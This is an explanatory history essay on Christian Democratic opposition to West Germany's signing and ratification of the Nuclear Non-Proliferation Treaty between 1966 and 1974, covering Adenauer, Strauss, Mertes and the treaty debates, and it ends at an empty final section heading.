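# The CDU/CSU and West Germany's ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1966–1974

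## What was West Germany asked to sign, and who could block it?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) aims to prevent more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened it for signature on 1 July 1968. West Germany signed on 28 November 1969 but did not become a party until 2 May 1975. Much of the resistance to the treaty came from the Christian Democrats, who led the government until the autumn of 1969 and then led the opposition.

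### The bargain in the treaty

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear state make or acquire them. Under Article II, a non-nuclear state promises not to accept such weapons or control over them, not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek help in making them. Both articles also cover nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes such as excavation. In the memorandum to its ratification bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (1973), the West German government explained that this was because nobody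 could distinguish making a peaceful device from making a bomb with the technology of the day. The treaty does not define "control", and the two camps in Bonn argued for years over what the word covered.

Article III also requires each non-nuclear state to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna check all the uranium and plutonium in its peaceful nuclear industry, so that none of it can go into weapons unnoticed. The nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept such inspections. Other governments complained about this during the negotiations, and on 2 December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the agency inspect American nuclear plants too, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later. Both offers were voluntary, and neither became part of the treaty.

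In exchange, Article IV confirms every party's right to civil nuclear energy and commits all parties to trade in equipment and knowledge. Article V promises non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a low price, with no charge for research. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. In its memorandum, the government conceded that Article VI fits poorly with the rest of the treaty, which in substance limits who may arm and disarms nobody. Many non-nuclear states had pressed for the article because they wanted the nuclear states to accept a concrete duty. But it set no deadline and provided for no inspectors, while the non-nuclear states' own duties were exact and could be checked. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Twenty-five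 years after the treaty entered into force, a conference was to decide how long it should continue.

### What Adenauer renounced in 1954

West Germany's first chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had already declared in London on 3 October 1954 that the Federal Republic would "not manufacture in its territory" any atomic, biological or chemical weapons. The Western allies had made this promise a condition of German rearmament and entry into NATO, according to the historian Schrafstetter's *The Long Shadow of the Past*. Seven governments (West Germany, Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Britain) then wrote the declaration into a protocol, reprinted in the online collection German History in Documents and Images (GHDI) as *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954). The protocol took effect on 6 May 1955, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Protocol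 No.III on the Control of Armaments* (1954).

The promise was firm within its limits. Adenauer accepted supervision by an agency of the seven governments. He also gave up long-range missiles, larger warships and strategic bombers, but the seven governments' council could later lift that ban by a two-thirds majority at NATO's request. The protocol provides no such way to lift the ban on atomic weapons.

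The promise was narrower than readers often assume. The declaration covers only manufacture, and only on West German soil, although the abstract that GHDI prints above the text describes a renunciation of the "development, production, and use" of atomic weapons. As Schrafstetter points out, the declaration did not rule out buying a bomb from an ally or building one jointly in another country. In November 1954, a British MP named Wyatt asked whether the agreements needed an extra protocol, since he found no specific limit in them on West German stocks of atomic weapons. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, replied that another article already gave the allies an adequate means of controlling possession (Hansard, 1954). Bonn had also made no promise to the Soviet Union or, in this protocol, to the United States.

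Adenauer meant to keep the gaps open. According to the historian Hans-Peter Schwarz in *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*, he never accepted non-nuclear status as permanent, and in 1957 his government quietly began nuclear cooperation with France and Italy, which General de Gaulle broke off after returning to power in 1958. In his memoirs, Adenauer presented the renunciation itself as conditional. He recalled that the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had reminded him in London of the doctrine of *rebus sic stantibus*, by which a treaty binds only while the circumstances behind it last. Count Kielmansegg, the only other German in the room, told Schwarz in 1989 that neither man had used the phrase. In his account, Dulles thanked the chancellor, and Adenauer answered that he wanted his twelve divisions first and would talk further after that. The two accounts differ on what Dulles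 conceded, but Adenauer treats the matter as unsettled in both.

Adenauer's governments sought a share in their allies' nuclear weapons rather than a German bomb programme. Schwarz thinks that Adenauer would probably have liked West Germany to be a nuclear power like Britain or France, had it been possible, but knew that an open attempt would have been political suicide at home and would have turned the allies as well as Moscow against him. From 1958 the West German army received launchers for American warheads that stayed in American custody. Bonn then hoped for a NATO nuclear fleet with multinational crews, but Washington gave up the plan in the mid-1960s. That left West Germany with a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group, where NATO allies consult on nuclear strategy.

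The NPT would therefore close off nuclear options for West Germany without taking away any weapons. The government's list in the Bundestag paper of 1973 sets out how far the treaty went beyond the promise of 1954. West Germany would also give up owning nuclear weapons and gaining direct or indirect control over them. The new promise would apply everywhere, while the old one had applied only on West German territory. Bonn would owe it to every party to the treaty, not just to its allies. Those parties included the Soviet Union, which would for the first time have a treaty right to complain about West German nuclear policy.

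### Parties and people

The Christian Democratic Union (CDU) ran everywhere in West Germany except Bavaria, where its more conservative sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU), ran instead. In the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, the two formed a single CDU/CSU group. Their main rival was the Social Democratic Party (SPD), and the small liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP) could give either side a majority. The CDU/CSU and the SPD governed together in the Grand Coalition from December 1966 to October 1969. The SPD and FDP then formed a government without the CDU/CSU.

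Adenauer (CDU) had been chancellor from 1949 to 1963 and spoke against the treaty almost until his death in April 1967. Franz Josef Strauss, chairman of the CSU and a former defence minister, was finance minister in the Grand Coalition and the treaty's loudest opponent in the cabinet. Kurt Georg Kiesinger (CDU) led that cabinet as chancellor. His foreign minister, SPD chairman Willy Brandt, wanted to sign the treaty and became chancellor in October 1969. Kurt Birrenbach, an industrialist, was one of the CDU's foreign policy specialists in the Bundestag. Alois Mertes worked on disarmament in the Foreign Office during the Grand Coalition and was one of the officials who hoped to keep West Germany out of the treaty. He entered the Bundestag for the CDU in 1972.

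Hardly anyone in the West German leadership liked the NPT. An American diplomat reported in November 1967 that he knew of no supporter among the fifty or sixty leading politicians and officials in Bonn. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, an introduction to documents from German archives, quotes his remark with approval. Those who argued for signing mostly did so because they thought the country had no real choice.

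### From signature to deposit

Under the Basic Law, West Germany's constitution, the Federation is responsible for foreign relations, and the cabinet may negotiate and sign a treaty without first asking parliament. By signing, a state declares that it intends to join, but Article IX of the NPT requires it to ratify the treaty before being bound by it.

Parliament acts between the two steps. Article 59(2) of the Basic Law requires a federal law of consent for any treaty that regulates the political relations of the Federation or touches matters of federal legislation. The government's bill explained in one sentence that the NPT regulated political relations and so fell under this rule. Such a law is brief, and its first article approves the treaty as it stands. The Bundestag can accept or reject the treaty but cannot reword a text that dozens of other states have already ratified. The 1973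 bill listed "none" under the heading "Alternatives".

The bill went first to the Bundesrat, where the West German state governments vote on federal laws. It gave its opinion on 6 July 1973. The state governments welcomed measures against the use of nuclear weapons, but warned that the treaty must not put German industry at a disadvantage against competitors in nuclear-weapon states and in countries outside the treaty. They also complained that they had not had time to examine the long and complicated agreement on inspections, and reserved their final position. The federal government replied that it saw no danger to industry, and on 10 September Brandt sent the whole file to the Bundestag.

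After the Bundestag passes a law, it goes back to the Bundesrat. Under the Basic Law, some laws cannot pass without the Bundesrat's consent. To all others it can only object, and a majority of the members of the Bundestag can override the objection. If two-thirds of the Bundesrat objects, the override also requires two-thirds in the Bundestag. The opening formula of the NPT bill, as the Bundestag printed it, mentions only the Bundestag and not the Bundesrat's consent, so the government evidently regarded it as a law that the states could delay but not stop. In 1973, states led by the CDU or CSU had a slim majority in the Bundesrat, which was enough for an objection but far short of two-thirds.

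Once the Federal President has signed and published the consent law, the government may ratify the treaty by depositing a document, the instrument of ratification, with the governments in London, Moscow and Washington. If a state ratifies after the treaty is already in force, the treaty takes effect for that state on the day of deposit. The consent law permits the deposit but does not set a date for it.

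West Germany also faced an obstacle outside its constitution because it belonged to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which ran its own inspection system. The Euratom treaty required Bonn to submit the NPT to the European Commission for an opinion. On 11 July 1968 the Commission answered that the aims of the two treaties were compatible, but it insisted that the five Euratom members without nuclear weapons hold back ratification, or at least the deposit, until Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on how the IAEA would check Euratom's inspections. The two organisations and the member states concerned signed that verification agreement on 5 April 1973, so even an enthusiastic government in Bonn would have had to wait several years between signature and deposit.

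### Vetoes and threats

In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary for any change in the status quo. Institutional veto players, which can include a president or a second chamber, get that position from the constitution. Partisan veto players are parties whose votes a government needs. According to the textbook chapter *Veto Players*, a party that joins a coalition typically acquires a veto over policy changes. Tsebelis argues that change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their positions, and more united internally. Internal unity matters here because the CDU/CSU was far from united on the NPT.

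By this definition, the Bundestag majority had a veto over ratification, but the Bundesrat, with its weak right of objection, did not. Nobody in parliament had a formal veto over signature. As finance minister, Strauss had no right under the Basic Law to stop a treaty, but he could make threats. In February 1967 he wrote to Kiesinger that he would "fight against" the NPT and, in the Wilson Center's reading of the letter, made it plain that accession was unthinkable while he was in the cabinet and the CSU was in the coalition. In September 1968 he told CSU colleagues that he would also dissolve the party's joint Bundestag group with the CDU if the government prepared to sign.

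A threat to leave the coalition is a different kind of power from a formal veto. A consent law fails without a majority in the Bundestag, regardless of what anyone believes. A threat to leave works only if the chancellor expects the party to carry it out and would rather give up the treaty than lose the partner. The Grand Coalition had seats to spare, so the CSU's influence over Kiesinger cannot have come from its votes alone. That influence also depended on being in government. The CDU and CSU left office in October 1969, and with no coalition left to threaten, they could not prevent Brandt's cabinet from signing within six weeks. They still had a minority in the Bundestag, where the SPD and FDP held a thin majority until the election of November 1972 and a comfortable one afterwards.

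| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature in London, Moscow and Washington |
| 28 November 1969 | West Germany signs |
| 10 September 1973 | Brandt sends the ratification bill to the Bundestag |
| 20 February 1974 | The Bundestag votes on the bill |
| 2 May 1975 | West Germany deposits its instrument of ratification and becomes a party |

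## Why did Adenauer and Strauss compare the treaty to Morgenthau and Versailles?

According to writers on the NPT, Adenauer called the treaty a "Morgenthau-Plan im Quadrat" (a Morgenthau Plan squared) and Strauss called it a "Versailles von kosmischen Ausmaßen" (a Versailles of cosmic dimensions) during the West German campaign against it. Each phrase recalled an attempt by the victors of a world war to keep Germany weak.

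### Where the slogans come from

The slogans are often quoted without a date, occasion or audience, and their famous wording is best treated as an attribution, but the comparisons behind them are better sourced. *Bonn und die Bombe*, the political scientist Matthias Küntzel's history of West German nuclear policy, traces the Versailles comparison to an article Strauss published in the weekly *Rheinischer Merkur* on 27 August 1965, ten days after the United States presented its first draft of a non-proliferation treaty. Strauss, who then held no ministry, wrote that a Germany under "eine Art 'militärisches Versailles'" (a kind of military Versailles) would be a nightmare to any reasonable person, because it would have the world's third-largest economy yet suffer discrimination from both West and East. He added that one could work out from history when a new Führer type would promise such a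 country nuclear weapons or worse, and probably obtain them.

A federal election was three weeks away, but Küntzel doubts that votes mattered much to the CSU on this question. The far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) entered seven state parliaments between 1966 and 1968, after Strauss's article, and the CSU kept attacking the treaty long after the NPD had faded.

The Morgenthau phrase is harder to trace. *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen* (Geppert and Löttel, *Historische Zeitschrift*, 2025) quotes several of Adenauer's attacks on the treaty between 1965 and 1967, but the phrase is not among them. A Morgenthau comparison with a clear author and year comes from Marcel Hepp, who was Strauss's personal aide and ran the CSU newspaper *Bayernkurier*. Hepp wrote in 1968 that Morgenthau had been "ein blutiges Greenhorn" (a bloody greenhorn) next to the accomplices in Geneva, where the powers negotiated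 the treaty. He also called the NPT the have-nots' deed of surrender.

Adenauer had used the language of Versailles well before the treaty existed. In March 1959 he told journalists that the arms control zones then under discussion for central Europe would give the former victors some political control over Germany. He said that no German would sign a "Diktatfrieden", a dictated peace, as long as he was chancellor.

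### Morgenthau and the fear for industry

In September 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the American treasury secretary, proposed to break Germany up and strip the Ruhr of its heavy industry, so that the country could never again equip an army. Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a short version at Quebec, under which Germany would become "primarily agricultural and pastoral in its character". Roosevelt backed away within weeks, after American newspapers had reported the plan. By then Nazi propaganda was presenting it to Germans as a Jewish plot to destroy them, and Morgenthau's name kept some of that association after the war.

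Calling the NPT a Morgenthau Plan squared implied that the nuclear powers would ruin German industry under cover of arms control. West Germans had high hopes for their nuclear industry in 1967. A new federal programme almost doubled state spending on nuclear energy that year, according to Küntzel, and forecasters expected reactors to supply 35 to 40 per cent of the country's electricity by 1980. One study estimated that more than 200 billion marks in exports were at stake up to 1990. Friedrich Zimmermann of the CSU, who chaired the Bundestag's defence committee, warned in January 1967 that others could use a ban on working with nuclear powers on weapons as a pretext for paralysing whole branches of German research and industry. Hepp predicted that the inspectors from Vienna would put an end to every joint Franco-German plant.

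Küntzel reports that the industry's own spokesmen soon lost patience and began to defend themselves against the "Hysterie" of the treaty's opponents, a word he cites from the March 1967 issue of the trade journal *atw*. He also doubts that the country needed nuclear power as badly as the politicians claimed. Coal mines were closing in large numbers that year, so an energy shortage was unlikely, and the first orders for commercial reactors owed more to political pressure than to economics.

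The comparison to Morgenthau also exaggerated the treaty's effect on industry. Morgenthau wanted to remove existing factories, whereas the NPT would leave German reactors running, put their fuel under inspection and confirm the country's right to build more. Opponents could reasonably fear that inspections would cost money or expose trade secrets, but neither would have reduced West Germany to an agricultural economy.

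### Versailles and the fear of inferiority

The Treaty of Versailles of 28 June 1919 cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Allied officers supervised the disarmament inside Germany. The victors had allowed the German delegation to comment only in writing, and Germans of nearly every party called the result a *Diktat*. Hitler later won support by promising to overturn it. Strauss's line about a new Führer type relied on his readers knowing this history, and it implied that foreigners who humiliated Germany again would get another Hitler.

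The comparison with Versailles fits the NPT better than the one with Morgenthau. Like the NPT, Versailles set exact limits for one side and held the other only to a vague promise. Its military chapter opened by requiring Germany to disarm so that all nations could begin to limit their armaments, but the victors never agreed on a general limit. An opponent of the NPT could make much the same complaint about Article VI. But Versailles punished one defeated country, while the NPT put Sweden, Japan and Italy in the same class as West Germany and let any of them leave on three months' notice. Bonn could also comment on the drafts through its allies, and Washington changed some of them as a result.

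Adenauer's recorded complaints are mostly about West Germany's status. Geppert and Löttel quote the diary of his son Paul, whom he told in July 1965 that Germany supplied the most soldiers for the defence of Europe but lacked the technical means to match. That September he told Paul that the treaty amounted to an American-Soviet standstill agreement with the Germans as its victims, and that the country would sink to "second class". Early in 1967 he complained to Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, that the two great nuclear powers were dividing the world between them at the expense of countries without nuclear weapons. He found it outrageous that Washington would even consider a treaty that made West Germany permanently inferior.

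Adenauer complained publicly about the proposed inspections in his last major speech, at the Ateneo in Madrid on 16 February 1967. He argued that it was absurd to inspect only the states without nuclear weapons, and said, "We cannot become inspected objects of the ruling nuclear states."

An older worry about protection lay behind the question of rank. In November 1956, just after the United States had turned against Britain and France over Suez, Adenauer told his cabinet that the nuclear great powers could either fight, which would be terrible, or divide the rule of the world between them, in which case all other countries would count for nothing. By 1967 he no longer believed that the Americans would defend West Germany. He told Kissinger that no president would risk nuclear war for Berlin, and that only Soviet uncertainty about this kept the Germans safe. The NPT looked to him like the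 division of power he had predicted ten years before.

### Strauss's letter of 15 February 1967

The day before the Madrid speech, Strauss sent Kiesinger his own objections in a one-page letter marked "Personal!", which the Wilson Center has published in translation as *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger* (1967). Press reports and telephone calls from members of the European Economic Community's Commission in Brussels had prompted him to write. He suspected that Brandt, on a visit to America, had raised misgivings, accepted soothing explanations and then hinted that Germany would sign.

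In his letter, Strauss claimed that the treaty would reduce Germany to the "divided object of a super-cartel of the world powers", end Europe's chances of political union and destroy what was left of the alliance spirit in NATO. The first charge is close to Adenauer's picture of two owners sharing out the world. Strauss did not explain the second charge in the letter, but he had done so in 1965. He thought a European nuclear force was possible only if states without nuclear weapons helped pay for it and contributed their scientists in return for a say in strategy. The American draft of 1965 forbade non-nuclear states to help make nuclear weapons, and Strauss called that clause the treaty's real catch.

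As for NATO, Strauss gave no reasons, but many in Bonn shared the grievance. An American briefing paper of April 1967 recorded German resentment that Washington had sought agreement with Moscow on a preliminary text in the autumn of 1966 before consulting its allies.

The letter's charge of blackmail concerned nuclear fuel. West German reactors depended on enriched uranium from the United States, and Strauss wrote that Washington was "allegedly" threatening to withhold it. Three lines later he treated the threat as fact, calling it "the American blackmail", to which no German government should yield. He offered no evidence for it. The draft treaty that Washington was discussing with its allies that April restricted trade in nuclear material by requiring suppliers to insist on international safeguards. A country that stayed outside the treaty could still have bought fuel if it accepted those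 safeguards.

Strauss expected his colleagues to justify joining the treaty by arguing that "we anyways have no choice", and he warned privately that he would under no circumstances consent to a cabinet decision on that basis. He would fight the treaty "with ultimate vigor", first inside the government and his party and then in public. For him the treaty had become a matter of conscience rather than tactics. His refusal to accept a cabinet decision in favour of joining soon became public, and Küntzel cites a report of it in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* of 18 February.

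Strauss named no article he wanted changed and no concession he wanted in return for his consent. A minister bargaining for a better text would normally have named one or the other. The superpowers had not yet agreed on a joint draft, so he was rejecting the idea of the treaty rather than its final wording.

### Did Adenauer want a bomb?

Contemporaries suspected that talk of equality concealed a wish for nuclear weapons, and historians still disagree about Adenauer's aims. Geppert and Löttel describe two schools. The larger one holds that he reluctantly accepted the renunciation of 1954 as a condition of joining the West. The biographer Henning Köhler goes furthest, arguing that Adenauer gave up German nuclear weapons for good in 1954 and dismissing his remark to Dulles about first getting his twelve divisions as idle talk. The other school, which includes Küntzel and whose best-known member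 is the American historian Marc Trachtenberg, believes that Adenauer's central and carefully hidden aim was to make West Germany a sovereign nuclear power.

The second school can point to what Adenauer told his ministers in 1956. In July, after reports that Washington planned to cut its troops and rely more on nuclear weapons, he told the cabinet that the promise of 1954 held only while circumstances stayed the same. In October he wanted West Germany to use Euratom to gain the ability to make nuclear weapons itself as fast as possible. According to an extract from the minutes of 19 December, he called for producing them on German soil. A month later the chancellery asked all recipients of the minutes to exchange the page, and the sentence is missing from the official version. When Strauss, as defence minister, was arranging the secret cooperation with France and Italy, Adenauer encouraged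 him, according to Strauss's memoirs, but added that if there was trouble he knew nothing about it.

The lack of any plan for a weapons programme is evidence on the other side. Geppert and Löttel read minutes of the Federal Defence Council, the cabinet committee for military matters, and unpublished papers from Adenauer's estate. They found no serious discussion of whether West Germany could afford or staff a programme, how long it would take, or who would protect the country in the meantime. When de Gaulle suggested in July 1960 that Germany could not do without nuclear weapons for ever, Adenauer did not take up the hint. In January 1963 he told de Gaulle that Germany wanted no atomic bombs unless world events forced it to have them.

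The two historians think that sentence fairly summarizes his policy. In their view, he never pursued a national bomb but refused to rule one out, because he feared that West Germany would otherwise become a third-rate power whose soldiers would be slaughtered in other countries' nuclear war. They add that both schools had neglected Adenauer's distrust of his own countrymen. He considered them unsteady and easily led, and so had reason to hesitate before putting such a weapon in their hands. Strauss used the same fear of a German relapse to argue instead that only equal treatment would keep the Germans steady.

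Geppert and Löttel concede that they cannot prove this motive. The replaced page of December 1956 also weakens their argument from silence, because it shows that the chancellery was willing to alter the record. Still, hiding the engineers, money and site that a weapons programme needs would have taken far more than a new page in the minutes. The evidence better supports the view that Adenauer wanted to keep the option than the view that he had decided to use it.

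That is enough to explain his anger at the NPT. He could tolerate a renunciation he could call provisional, but not one without a time limit. It also affects how far to trust his memoirs. Adenauer wrote the volume with the Dulles story while the treaty was under discussion, and Geppert and Löttel think he wanted to defend his 1954 position against Germans who were ready to accept non-nuclear status for good. When he asked two former aides about the story in 1965, Herbert Blankenhorn could not remember it, and Walter Hallstein confirmed the gist but would not say that everyone present had accepted Dulles's statement without objection. Adenauer had also told the story differently to the Defence Council in 1961, when he said that Dulles had made the remark to him in private.

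### What did Strauss want?

Strauss left more explicit statements, and most of them point to a shared force. As defence minister, he told the Defence Council in December 1961 that it would be logical for Germany to follow Britain and France. According to the minutes, he then said, "That, however, is impossible", and proposed a NATO nuclear force instead. After Washington lost interest in such a force, he turned to Europe. The *Bayernkurier* wrote on 4 March 1967 that West Germany should merge into a European security structure that possessed nuclear weapons.

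Küntzel believes that Strauss and his party had ruled out a German force only for the time being, and that Europe was a substitute. He quotes Strauss's memoirs, which express regret over the promise of 1954 and argue that Adenauer could have avoided it by standing firm. Strauss also thought the Germans showed weak character in not considering themselves morally mature enough to control atomic weapons, which he counted among the means of sovereignty. These are the strongest statements on record of a national ambition, but he published them two decades after the dispute. Schwarz remarks that neither Strauss nor his many enemies had any interest in playing down his part in nuclear policy.

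Strauss's aim in 1967 was therefore most likely a European nuclear force in which Germany had a real say. He thought a country without such a say was not fully sovereign, so he hardly separated the demand for this force from the demand for equal status. The treaty would deprive him of a prospect that was already remote, since nobody was building such a force and France, the obvious partner, showed no sign of sharing its weapons.

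In 1967 the American political scientist Catherine Kelleher, who had interviewed West Germany's nuclear policy elite, reported real sympathy among some officials for a programme that stopped just short of a bomb. The country would have expanded its civil nuclear industry until it could switch to making plutonium for weapons within a month or even a week. Küntzel, who reports her findings, adds that only a minority of the nuclear experts ever thought of the industry in this way.

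### The American reading

Malin (1967), a State Department official, suspected another motive. In *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a background paper drafted for President Johnson's trip to Adenauer's funeral in April 1967, he traced all the German objections to "one basic unspoken consideration". He thought the Germans were reluctant to give up access to nuclear arms forever without some prospect that the Soviet Union would soften its opposition to reunification. On this reading, West Germany could still use the possibility of acquiring nuclear arms as leverage in a future negotiation with Moscow, and the NPT would give up that leverage for nothing in return.

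Malin also wrote that many important Christian Democrats wanted equal standing and had seen the multinational NATO fleet as a way to regain the international position they thought Germany deserved. The treaty ruled out that fleet and any similar arrangement short of a complete European federation. He had also heard that Kiesinger might need a time limit, perhaps of fifteen years, to make the treaty acceptable to his own party.

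The reunification motive fits much of the CDU. Küntzel describes the same resentment there, that the Kremlin would get West Germany's renunciation without conceding anything on the German question. It fits Strauss less well. He complained in his letter that Germany would become a "divided" object of the great powers, but he did not suggest that Soviet movement on reunification would change his mind. The fears Adenauer expressed to his son and to Kissinger were about rank and American protection. Malin had to infer the reunification motive because, by his own account, nobody was voicing it, and by attributing all the opposition to it he made the opponents look more united than they were.

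Malin expected the latest changes to the draft to remove most German problems with its wording, but Kiesinger would still have to decide whether German interests could be reconciled with "the very concept of the Treaty". Strauss had already decided that they could not.

American officials also had reason to think the complaints about weakness were exaggerated. George McGhee, the ambassador in Bonn, counted the American warheads stationed in the Federal Republic and called it "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world" (quoted in National Security Archive, *West German Conservatives Feared Signing NPT Would Leave the Federal Republic "Defenseless"*). An opponent of the treaty would have replied that the Americans controlled those warheads.

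### How others answered

The slogans won less support than Adenauer and Strauss hoped. Küntzel, citing *Der Spiegel* of early 1967, reports that Strauss failed to start a wave of outrage, even with the help of Hepp and of Axel Springer, the country's most powerful newspaper publisher. The treaty did attract nationalist anger early that year, and Malin counted "a critical and vocal press" among Kiesinger's difficulties. But the excitement stayed largely among officials, members of parliament, scientists and editorial writers. There was little popular enthusiasm for the treaty either. The *New York Times* counted twelve demonstrations for it at the Easter marches of 1967, and the student movement cared far more about Vietnam and the planned emergency laws.

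The SPD was in an awkward position because it shared several of the complaints. It also wanted to protect the nuclear industry, which it made a condition for signing, and it had wanted the treaty to leave the NATO fleet possible. It disagreed with Strauss about priorities. Brandt and his advisers thought that refusing to sign would isolate West Germany and wreck the new policy towards Eastern Europe before it had begun, and the injury to German pride seemed small to them by comparison.

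The Bundestag debated the treaty on 27 April 1967, in the week of Adenauer's funeral, after the two governing parties had submitted a joint question to the government. The contents list of the Bundestag's *106. Sitzung* (1967) shows Brandt, Birrenbach and Zimmermann among the speakers and Kiesinger as the last, but does not include Strauss. The FDP, the only opposition party, made the bluntest reply to the demand for equality. Its spokesman Fritz-Rudolf Schultz pointed out that West Germany was spending heavily on launchers for warheads that its allies did not intend to hand over. He compared the country to a man defending himself with an unloaded pistol, and said critics in Eastern Europe concluded from the expense that Bonn still hoped to get the warheads.

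Among Christian Democrats the reaction ranged from agreement to embarrassed silence. Gerhard Schröder, the CDU defence minister, reportedly forbade his ministry's staff to comment publicly on the treaty. Hepp sneered in 1968 that some in the CDU had been indoctrinated by American assurances, and that others opposed the treaty at heart but feared American blackmail if Bonn refused to ratify. Küntzel counts Birrenbach and Rainer Barzel, the CDU/CSU leader in the Bundestag, among the fearful. Men like these disliked the NPT nearly as much as Strauss did, but they would not join him in a campaign against Washington. Strauss had also failed to rouse the public, so he increasingly tried to block the treaty from inside the coalition.

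## Were the objections to the treaty's text sound?

Alois Mertes made the most complete case against the treaty's wording at the end of the dispute. On 20 February 1974, shortly before the Bundestag voted, he explained why eight of the fifteen CDU/CSU members of the foreign affairs committee had opposed ratification. Kurt Birrenbach had supported ratification but was ill that day, so Mertes read out Birrenbach's report before giving his own, according to the stenographic record, the Bundestag's *81. Sitzung* (1974).

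Mertes, who used none of the slogans about Morgenthau and Versailles, said his group wanted to keep the renunciation of 1954 and would accept a non-proliferation treaty that was fair, clearly worded and truly universal. He called it slander to suspect the group of hidden nuclear ambitions. The group objected to the timing of ratification, to the treaty's unequal duties and, above all, to the ambiguity of Articles I and II.

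### Was 1974 the wrong time to ratify?

Mertes thought the political conditions of 1968 no longer existed. Governments had concluded the treaty in the hope of détente, but seven weeks later Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Between 1970 and 1973 Bonn and its allies made further agreements with the Soviet Union and its partners, and by 1973 the two sides were quarrelling over what those agreements meant. Mertes saw no reason to add another treaty whose central terms were unclear.

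The treaty had not become universal either. Mertes counted twelve states that could have built nuclear weapons. Australia, Canada and Sweden had ratified the treaty. Italy, Japan, Switzerland and West Germany had signed but not ratified it, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa had not signed. He thought it unfair to point to the many other parties, such as Afghanistan and Bolivia, because they were giving up weapons they could not have had anyway. The treaty would bind West Germany but not India or Israel, although Washington had designed it with crisis regions like theirs in mind.

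He was right about India, which exploded a nuclear device three months later. Every other state on his list except Israel eventually joined, though South Africa, Argentina and Brazil did so only in the 1990s. None of the twelve would have joined if each had waited for the rest.

Brandt had long argued that West Germany could not behave like the other hesitant states. In *Letter, Minister Willy Brandt to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger* (1968), he wrote that people would regret it if Brazil, India, Japan or Sweden hesitated, but that if Germany did, the credibility of Bonn's détente policy was at stake. Martin Bangemann of the FDP, who reported for the committee's majority in 1974, similarly warned that a refusal would make it look as if West Germany wanted a share in controlling nuclear weapons, and that the longer Mertes protested his innocence, the more suspicion he would arouse. Mertes called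 out that appearances must not dictate the decision.

As an alternative, Mertes's group wanted to ratify the verification agreement at once and put off the NPT until the future of détente, Europe and the alliance was clearer. Italy was also planning to ratify the verification agreement first, so that it could keep receiving nuclear fuel. But the committee's majority held that the agreement presupposed membership of the NPT. The government said that the negotiators had left out a clause to this effect only because they took the link for granted.

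Postponing ratification also put West Germany's supply of nuclear fuel at risk. The United States had kept delivering enriched uranium, over Soviet objections, because it expected Bonn to ratify the verification agreement within a reasonable time. It had not expressly made ratification of the NPT a condition, but the West German government told the committee that Washington saw the two agreements as linked, at least politically. The oil crisis of that winter had made a secure supply of fuel more important.

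A better argument for delay was that Bonn was getting nothing in return. For almost twenty years, Mertes said, the West had tied its concessions on security to Soviet concessions on the German question, and the NPT largely abandoned this link. Moscow certainly wanted West German ratification. In the spring of 1970 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed in writing that Bonn make a direct promise to the Soviet Union to ratify as soon as possible. But Brandt had already signed by then, and Mertes did not explain how further delay would persuade Moscow to make concessions in return for something it had every reason to expect. He also set no test for when the outlook would be clear enough, so his group could have postponed the decision indefinitely.

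### Were the duties unequal?

Nobody in the committee seriously denied that the objections to the treaty's text were sound. Birrenbach wanted to ratify, but he too complained that the treaty divided the world by criteria that had lost their justification 29 years after the war. Mertes compared the treaty with UN General Assembly Resolution 2028, which had called in 1965 for an acceptable balance between the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states. Article VI required only good-faith negotiations on disarmament. Mertes did not regard the American-Soviet arms agreements of 1972 as disarmament, and he quoted Chancellor Brandt, who had told the United Nations in September 1973 that whoever has nuclear power does not yet have morality on his side.

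The Grand Coalition had also tried to get a ban on nuclear threats and blackmail into the treaty. It obtained a preamble reference to the UN Charter's general ban on force, and the Security Council adopted a separate resolution on help for non-nuclear states under nuclear attack. Any such help would require a Council decision, which the Soviet Union could veto. The government conceded in its memorandum to the Bundestag that the resolution gave West Germany no additional security.

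Mertes concluded that if the nuclear powers could put their security before disarmament, the same principle had to apply to every state. He thought accepting two classes of states was justifiable only if the negotiations promised in Article VI soon produced lasting results, and he saw no sign of such results. His doubts about Article VI were well founded. The United States and Russia did cut their arsenals deeply after the late 1980s, but all five recognised nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

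The treaty's inequality was still a weak reason for West Germany to stay out. Mertes and his colleagues said they did not want a national nuclear force and would solemnly repeat the renunciation of 1954 to their allies, so the inequality took away little that they wanted for their country. It did hurt West Germany's standing and make the treaty a poor bargain, but refusing to join would not have made the nuclear powers disarm.

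Commercial inequality had worried the industry more, and on this point the opponents had largely got what they wanted. The United States had been negotiating with the IAEA since May 1973 on carrying out Johnson's promise. The Americans planned to open all sensitive civil plants, such as those for enrichment and reprocessing, to full inspection and their ordinary power stations to spot checks. The committee agreed almost unanimously that the verification agreement would not significantly distort competition. It also saw little danger of industrial espionage, because the inspectors would work mainly with instruments at fixed points. Mertes did not doubt that the United States would keep its promise, and he directed his main criticism at the weapons clauses.

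### What do "control" and "indirectly" mean?

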